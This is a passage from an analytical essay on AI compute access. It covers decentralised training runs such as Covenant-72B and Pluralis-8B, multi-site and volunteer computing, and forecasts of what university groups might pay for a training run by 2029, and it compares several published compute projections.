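Covenant-72B was the largest run of its kind when Lidin and colleagues reported it in March 2026. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size from 2023, scored 65.6%, and INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%. LLaMA-2-70B did better on some other tests, such as HellaSwag (84.3% against 80.6%), but it had trained on nearly twice as much text. So Covenant-72B had roughly caught up with a good centralised model that was almost three years old.

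The reported waiting time is hard to square with the reported connection speeds. An update for 72 billion parameters takes up about 2 gigabytes even after compression, and each participant had to download up to 19 of them. At the stated limit of 500 Mbit/s, that takes about ten minutes:

19 × 2 gigabytes × 8 ÷ 0.5 Gbit/s ≈ 610 seconds

The paper gives 70 seconds. The limit may have applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs separately. If so, the participant needed about 4 Gbit/s, far more than an ordinary home connection provides.

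Covenant-72B's training was also hard to plan because the organisers couldn't be sure who would take part. Fewer people did than they expected, so they had to change the training schedule partway through to reach their target amount of text.

Pluralis-8B came closer to volunteer computing. The company Pluralis Research opened the training run to the public in May 2026, and over 40 days machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When a large group left at once, the model's error rose briefly, then fell back within a few thousand steps. The final error was close to that of a centralised reference run, but the reference used the same compression and stopped before halfway, so the comparison can't show how much the compression reduced quality.

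This was not really a network of home PCs. Participants needed a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and the median machine had 504 GB of ordinary memory, many times what a gaming PC has. Pluralis also ran the first and last groups of layers entirely on 24 of its own machines, and kept four more in each of the five groups between. If those 20 were the same kind as the 24, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the computing power.

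Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is easier to spread out. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful answers more likely. Scattered machines can generate the answers, since that only requires running the model, and they can use a version that is a few steps old. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters, according to Epoch AI. The machines that generated answers did about four times as much computing as the ones that adjusted the model. However, Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2, trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

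### How far could pooled training scale?

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used had been growing about 20-fold a year for internet runs and fivefold for leading models, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. At that rate internet runs would catch up in five to five and a half years. Epoch AI thought network speed would not prevent this, but doubted that the organisers of such runs could find enough chips.

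Epoch AI used two precedents to estimate how large networks of scattered machines might grow. Folding@home, at its peak of 2.43 exaFLOPS in 2020, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. The computers that maintain Bitcoin cost about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre of roughly a gigawatt, which could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations, enough to train a leading model in 2025. From this, Epoch AI concluded that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but were unlikely to catch up with training in large data centres this decade.

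The range depends on which network is used as the baseline. Templar, the largest network Epoch AI found, already delivered 0.9 exaFLOPS. Folding@home's peak was less than three times that, and the Bitcoin-sized data centre would be about 330 times that. By the more cautious count, Folding@home's peak was about 1 exaFLOPS, only slightly higher than Templar's figure.

Neither precedent is a close match. Folding@home grew because of a pandemic, and its computers rarely needed to communicate. Bitcoin automatically pays participants for work that, unlike a training update, anyone can check instantly. I am more confident that pooled training will stay behind than I am in either end of the range.

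Training AI on networks of scattered machines could matter even if it stays behind the leading models. If a network could train and publish a model like the leading ones of a few years earlier, people could use it without any large company's permission. Governments that regulate AI by monitoring large data centres might also miss the training run.

### Linking a few large data centres

Large companies want to train across several sites because one site may not have enough electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community training over the internet. The company owns or rents all the machines, can choose identical chips, and can lay or lease its own fibre. It doesn't have to recruit participants or check whether they are cheating.

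In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that, by November 2026, these limits were already pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond one data centre. Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to join sites in different regions.

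WhiteFibre already sells a smaller version of this kind of system, offering customers GPUs in two data centres 83 kilometres apart as a single cluster, according to *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026). Twelve strands of leased fibre join the two sites, and a signal takes about 0.4 milliseconds to cross, whereas Pluralis accepted delays of up to 80 milliseconds.

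Methods that suit volunteers also help these companies cope with chip failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million has a failure every 13 seconds, and in ordinary training one failure can stop everything. Google's newer version of DiLoCo divides the chips into groups that work independently. A central program combines updates from whichever groups are ready, giving more weight to those that have processed more text, and the others catch up later. In simulations of 2.4 million chips, 16 such groups did useful work 86% of the time, compared with 40% for a single group that could drop failed chips. Google's actual experiments used only thousands of chips, so the results for 2.4 million are still a forecast. If they hold up, the companies with the largest data centres may benefit from low-traffic training at least as much as people without data centres.

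### Running models on other people's PCs

A model that is too big for one home computer can run on several. In BigScience's *Petals*, a user loads part of a model and joins a network of people who run the other parts. Petals produces up to six tokens a second with a model of 70 billion parameters and four with one of 180 billion, which is fast enough for a chat but slow for long documents or programming. Delay probably matters more than bandwidth, because each token has to pass through every machine before the next can start. With eight machines and 20 milliseconds per handover, the network can't produce more than about six tokens a second, however fast the GPUs are.

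Smaller models avoid this because each one fits on a single gaming PC. Several start-ups want to pay PC owners to run them for customers, but Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* calls their profitability unproven. A Microsoft patent proposes training AI on idle gaming PCs and possibly rewarding their owners, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026). The patent does not indicate that Microsoft will build such a service.

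Unlike in the early days of volunteer computing, the pay could cover the electricity. A graphics card that draws 400 watts costs 8 cents an hour to run if electricity is 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the cheapest GPUs rent for around 43 cents an hour. That leaves about 35 cents an hour for the owner and the start-up to share, if customers keep the card busy. But the owner of the PC may still be able to read what customers send.

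Sharing is simpler when one person owns all the machines. In September 2026, Nvidia released PAIR, a free program that combines the idle computers on a home network to run AI models, as Slashdot's *Nvidia Launches Free Tool That Links Idle Computers* (2026) reported. Companies' own grids worked for much the same reason, since each company owned all the machines in its grid.

### Which of the grid's problems remain?

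Organisers have made the most progress on payment. Covenant-72B rewarded useful updates through Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own cryptocurrency. Pluralis hopes to pay contributors from a model's future income. It plans to give each participant only part of the model, so that nobody can copy all of it and use it for free. In the 2026 run, though, Pluralis had machines at every stage and its own servers regularly saved copies of the model's state, so contributors still had to trust the company.

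Training on uneven hardware has become manageable, partly because organisers turn away weak machines. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, Avraham and colleagues found that training still worked when some computers were ten times faster than others. But training runs only as fast as the slowest group of layers. Covenant-72B required equipment that would cost about $55,000 a month to rent at late-2026 prices, and people with one old graphics card still mostly can't take part.

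Motive looks like the hardest problem. At the efficiency of the centralised baseline, about 26 H100s would have matched the entire Pluralis-8B network:

26 × 40 days × 24 hours × $2.74 ≈ $68,000

By a similar calculation, renting the computing for Covenant-72B would cost around $900,000. Those sums are large for a hobbyist or a university department but small for a company that wants to sell a model, and renting avoids the problems of using strangers' machines. A developer who needs a thousand times more computing can't easily rent it, but no pooled network can supply that much either.

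The number of willing contributors is also small so far. Pluralis had limited places and turned away most of the people who wanted to join, but requests came from only 612 internet addresses, compared with the hundreds of thousands of computers that BOINC once had.

Donors with large clusters may do more for open models than thousands of small contributors. In September 2026 the non-profit project Marin began training an open model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says that the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the computing. The run needs about

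6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 operations

which is five times as much as Covenant-72B, from a single gift.

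## How should future access to AI computing power be projected?

A forecast of access should answer a question that somebody can settle later, such as what a research group at a British university will pay in October 2029, in 2026 dollars, for a training run of 10^23 operations. The group must be able to finish the run within 30 days, without having to order the compute more than 60 days ahead. The question "Will universities have access to AI compute in 2029?" is as vague as Foster and Kesselman's "computing power available to users".

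That much computing would be enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 2.4 trillion tokens. The question doesn't specify a chip or a type of seller, so it will still make sense if the H100 is obsolete by then. To settle it, someone collects three written quotes and takes the lowest. Free time on a public supercomputer doesn't count, because a committee decides who gets it.

An H100 that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need

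10^23 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69,000 hours

At October's price of $2.74 an hour, that costs about $190,000. Finishing in 30 days takes about 97 GPUs on a fast network.

### Six forecasts instead of one

Whether the group can buy this depends on six things that can change separately. The forecasts below are rough judgements, and each range is meant to have about an 80% chance of containing the answer.

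| Question | Position in 2025–26 | Forecast for late 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI compute will exist? | About 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 | 100 million to 1.6 billion |
| Who will own it? | Five American companies own 71% | The same five own 65–90% |
| How much will be open to outsiders? | The five leading developers use 40–50% of working chips; others rent or own the rest | 15–40% for everyone else |
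| What will the run cost? | About $190,000 | $50,000 to $400,000, most likely about $120,000 |
| May the group legally buy it? | Yes | 95% likely |
| Can the group get and use it? | Probably, if it can reserve 97 connected GPUs | 85% likely, if the purchase is legal |

The supply range is wide because differences in annual growth compound. If the stock grows by half each year from the end of 2025, it reaches about 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. If it triples each year, as it did in 2025, it reaches 1.6 billion.

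For the price, Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If sellers passed all of that on for three years, the run would cost

$190,000 ÷ 1.3^3 ≈ $86,000

If strong demand let sellers keep the whole gain, it would still cost $190,000. A group without experienced engineers might also get only half the speed assumed here, which would double the cost to $380,000. The cost would probably reach the bottom of the range only if there were a glut of chips, perhaps after a fall in AI investment.

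Multiplying the last two rows gives about an 81% chance (0.95 × 0.85) that the group can buy and use the computing at all. For a Chinese company, the figure for legality would be much lower, however cheap the chips became.

A simple alternative to this forecast is that the price stays at $190,000. If the true price turns out closer to that than to $120,000, the extra reasoning about price will have made the forecast less accurate.

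### How errors multiply

Suppose a forecaster estimates how many GPUs university groups can use by multiplying four estimates: the number of GPUs in the world, the share available to rent, the share of those that universities can legally and practically use, and the fraction of each chip's speed they obtain. Each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

If the errors are independent, some will probably cancel. Errors in multiplied quantities add up on a logarithmic scale, where independent errors combine as the square root of their number:

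3^√4 = 3^2 = 9

If all four err in the same direction, nothing cancels:

3^4 = 81

So an estimate of 1,000 GPUs could mean from about 110 to 9,000 if the errors are independent, and from 12 to 81,000 if they are fully correlated. Partly correlated errors fall in between, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair giving a combined uncertainty of about 32-fold. Anderson's 2012 forecast for volunteer computing had errors that compounded in this way, because it overestimated both the number of computers and the speed of each.

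Errors in AI forecasts may offset or compound each other. A boom in demand would lead to more chips than expected, but the leading developers might also take a larger share of them, so the two errors would partly cancel in an estimate of the chips left for everyone else. The same boom could raise the price a newcomer pays in several ways at once, by increasing rents, using up spare capacity and encouraging governments to restrict sales.

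This is a good reason to start from today's price, as the forecast above does, instead of estimating a price from the number of chips. Today's price already reflects supply and demand. The separate forecasts are still useful because they cover cases in which the group can't buy at any price and will show which assumption failed.

### What the leading projections predict

The most detailed projection is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Dean expected the world's AI compute to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. He multiplied two annual growth factors, 1.35 for chip efficiency and 1.65 for the quantity of chips produced, to get total growth of about 2.25 times a year. The main limits on production were advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth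 memory. He expected raw capacity in both to double each year, then divided that growth by 1.2 because the newer parts are harder to make.

This has held up well so far. Dean projected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that chip makers had sold about 20 million. He projected 40 million by the end of 2026, which may prove too low. In May, Epoch AI expected the total to grow at a similar rate in 2026 as in 2025, which would bring it to about 60 million.

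Dean also estimated who would use the chips, which few other forecasters attempted. He expected OpenAI's share to rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% three years later, on the assumption that it stayed in the lead. Users outside the leading developers, the big technology companies and China would fall from 41% to 22%. But their absolute amount would still grow about sixfold:

- End of 2024: 8.5 million × 41% ≈ 3.5 million
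- End of 2027: 100 million × 22% = 22 million

A university could find AI compute much easier to get than it was in 2024 and still fall further behind OpenAI. Forecasters need to specify whether "access" means how easily an institution can get compute or how much it has relative to companies like OpenAI.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, revises the AI Futures Project's longer-range figures, which implied 435 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030. It projects about 370 gigawatts by 2031, with annual growth slowing from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, mainly because there are too few of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. It gives the United States just under 70% of the 2031 total, China 15%, the rest of the world 11% and Europe a little over 5%. Measuring in gigawatts overstates China's share of computing capacity because its chips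 use more power for the same work. China currently has about 11% of AI compute measured by power, but only 5% measured in H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI has mostly extended past trends. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts if trends continued. The share of computing in government and academic machines had already fallen. In May 2025 Epoch AI also projected that the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations would rise from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. This model count comes closer to measuring access because it accounts for how compute is distributed, but one company could train many of those models.

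Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, has chapters on compute, investment, data, hardware and energy, but none on who will be able to buy computing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains why the trends might not continue. Investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion at once, and would rather pay for a tenfold one, look at the returns and then decide on the next. As projects take longer to build, each of these steps takes longer too.

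The International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasts electricity use rather than chips. Its 2025 report, *Energy demand from AI*, projected that all data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. The report started from the industry's projections of server shipments and adjusted them for supply limits. Its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts 2030 use at 950 terawatt-hours. The newest figure is roughly 1,000, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

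Such small revisions are reassuring, but the agency is much less certain about later years. In its 2025 scenarios, demand in 2035 ranged from about 700 terawatt-hours if people adopted AI slowly to more than 1,700 if they adopted it quickly. Other forecasters have revised their figures far more. In July 2026, BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, predicted that American data centres would need 194 gigawatts in 2035 (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). That was 83% more than its forecast seven months earlier and about 2.5 times its figure from April 2025.

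Electricity use is also a poor measure of what users get. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while some newer uses, such as generating video, take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

| Projection | What it mainly measures | What it leaves out about access |
|---|---|---|
| Dean | Chips, by owner and user | The price outsiders pay, and waiting times |
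| Europe 2031 | Data centre capacity, by region | Which customers in each region can use it |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | The largest machines | Small rentals and models sold by the token |
| IEA | Electricity used by all data centres | Owners, customers and prices of computing |

### Forecasts that were too low

Lowering all these projections because of what happened with the grid would be a mistake, since forecasts can also be too low. In August 2025 the research firm Omdia expected sales of AI chips for data centres to reach $207 billion that year and $286 billion in 2030. In an earlier edition of the same forecast, reported in UKTIN's *Omdia*, the firm had expected only $151 billion in 2029. Sales were on course to pass the old 2029 figure four years early.

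The newer forecast may also be too low, since it implies that the market will grow only about 7% a year after 2025. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and the IEA expected them to spend 75% more in 2026. Not all of that spending goes to chips, but the increase is hard to reconcile with such slow growth.

### Intelligence on a meter

The promise of computing as a utility has returned, this time for the output of AI models. In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an infrastructure conference that OpenAI foresees a future in which "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water" and people buy it from the company on a meter (transcript in Rev, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the ultimate goal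 was to make it "too cheap to meter".

A product sold by the meter can't also be "too cheap to meter." Altman acknowledged that this phrase came from the energy industry and "didn't quite work" there, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. He gave no price or date for the goal, so nobody can check whether it has been met. In many countries, an electricity company has to serve everyone in its area on regulated terms, whereas OpenAI can choose its customers and set its own prices.

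Altman was more useful on what happens if the plan fails. If there isn't enough computing, he said, the price gets very high and it "kind of goes to rich people", or society starts planning centrally who may use it. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it supports building more data centres, but two of the futures below fit his description well.

### Where the grid is a weak precedent

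Grid forecasters tended to overestimate demand, but that is weak evidence that AI forecasters are doing the same. Grid companies struggled to sell their spare capacity, whereas AI companies struggle to find enough capacity to serve their customers. The chip industry is already producing close to its maximum, according to Europe 2031, and the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. The grid also began with mostly idle office computers, which cost their owners little to lend, while an H100 left idle for a year costs its owner about $24,000 in lost rent at October's price.

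Many suppliers of AI compute also want it for themselves. According to Epoch AI, Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, and the rest serves DeepMind and Google's other products. SpaceX rents a data centre to Anthropic, which competes with SpaceX's own AI developer. An electricity company has little use for its power beyond selling it, but a company with GPUs can keep them if it thinks a better model is worth more than the rent. The history of grids and early cloud computing has no close match for this.

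The older cases are a better guide to who will own the machines and how hard it will be to change supplier.

### Four futures

These futures can overlap. In 2029, a British student might have cheap pay-per-use AI while a Chinese start-up can't legally rent chips and a hospital runs a small model on site.

In the first, competition makes metered AI cheap for almost everyone. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, cites estimates that the price of any level of AI capability falls about tenfold a year. A million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3 cost $60 in 2021 and $0.06 in 2024. The closest precedent is Amazon's early cloud, which turned a large purchase into a small hourly charge. But few people still want a model as good as GPT-3. If customers keep moving to better models and longer tasks, their bills can rise even as the price of each old capability falls. The rental price of chips also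 rose in 2026. Cheaper tokens alone would show only that people can use models, not that they can train them. A good early sign of this future would be sellers offering 100 connected GPUs at a week's notice, without a long contract, at prices that fall for a full year.

Concentration could happen even while tokens get cheaper. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start at 20% and quadruple their computing each year while the world's total triples. After five years they would have

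20% × (4 ÷ 3)^5 ≈ 84%

AI developers might sell less of their computing power to outsiders. In a part of his forecast that he labelled exploratory, Dean guessed that the leading developer would cut the share of its computing that serves outside customers from 33% in 2024 to 13% by late 2027, because its models would be more valuable doing AI research. The nearest precedent is the cloud market, which Amazon and Microsoft came to dominate, but they grew by selling to anyone who could pay.

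Money is the main obstacle to this future. Developers need revenue from customers to buy chips. Epoch AI calculates that once developers had absorbed most of the world's supply, growing fourfold a year would require investment to more than double annually. If investment started at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, it could grow that fast only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. An increase in how long developers use their best models internally before selling them would be an earlier warning than a change in who owns the chips.

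Governments could also decide who gets computing. The United States already does this for foreign buyers through export licences, and a severe shortage or a serious accident could lead it to set priorities at home. TeraGrid's allowances of processor hours are a mild precedent, and export controls are a closer one for companies that the law shuts out. Enforcement is difficult because smugglers have moved large numbers of chips, customers can rent through intermediaries, and China is developing its own supply. Strict rationing would also hurt the American companies that the government wants to succeed. The clearest sign of rationing at home would be a rule requiring domestic customers to get permission for a large training run or rental. For foreign customers, the main sign will be how officials interpret "significant" computing power in the November 2026 rule.

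Or people could stop renting AI computing power for most purposes. Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026) forecasts that AI from distant data centres will lose to machines that customers own, as time-sharing lost to minicomputers and PCs. Its example is a $6,699 MacBook that already runs OpenAI's largest open model. Novaknown also notes that ChatGPT's $200 monthly plan now buys half as much use as before.

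Spread over three years, the laptop costs about $186 a month, slightly less than the $200 plan but nine times as much as a $20 subscription, which also gives access to better models. The laptop makes more sense for someone who uses AI heavily, has private data or needs a powerful computer anyway. The comparison with time-sharing is also imperfect, because a PC owner in 1985 didn't need a time-sharing company to keep producing new software, while local AI depends on developers with large clusters training new models and giving them away. If they stopped, the laptop would keep working but its models would become outdated. The lag between the best model that fits on an ordinary laptop and the best one on sale is therefore a better indicator than laptop sales, especially if it stays under a year on long practical tasks.
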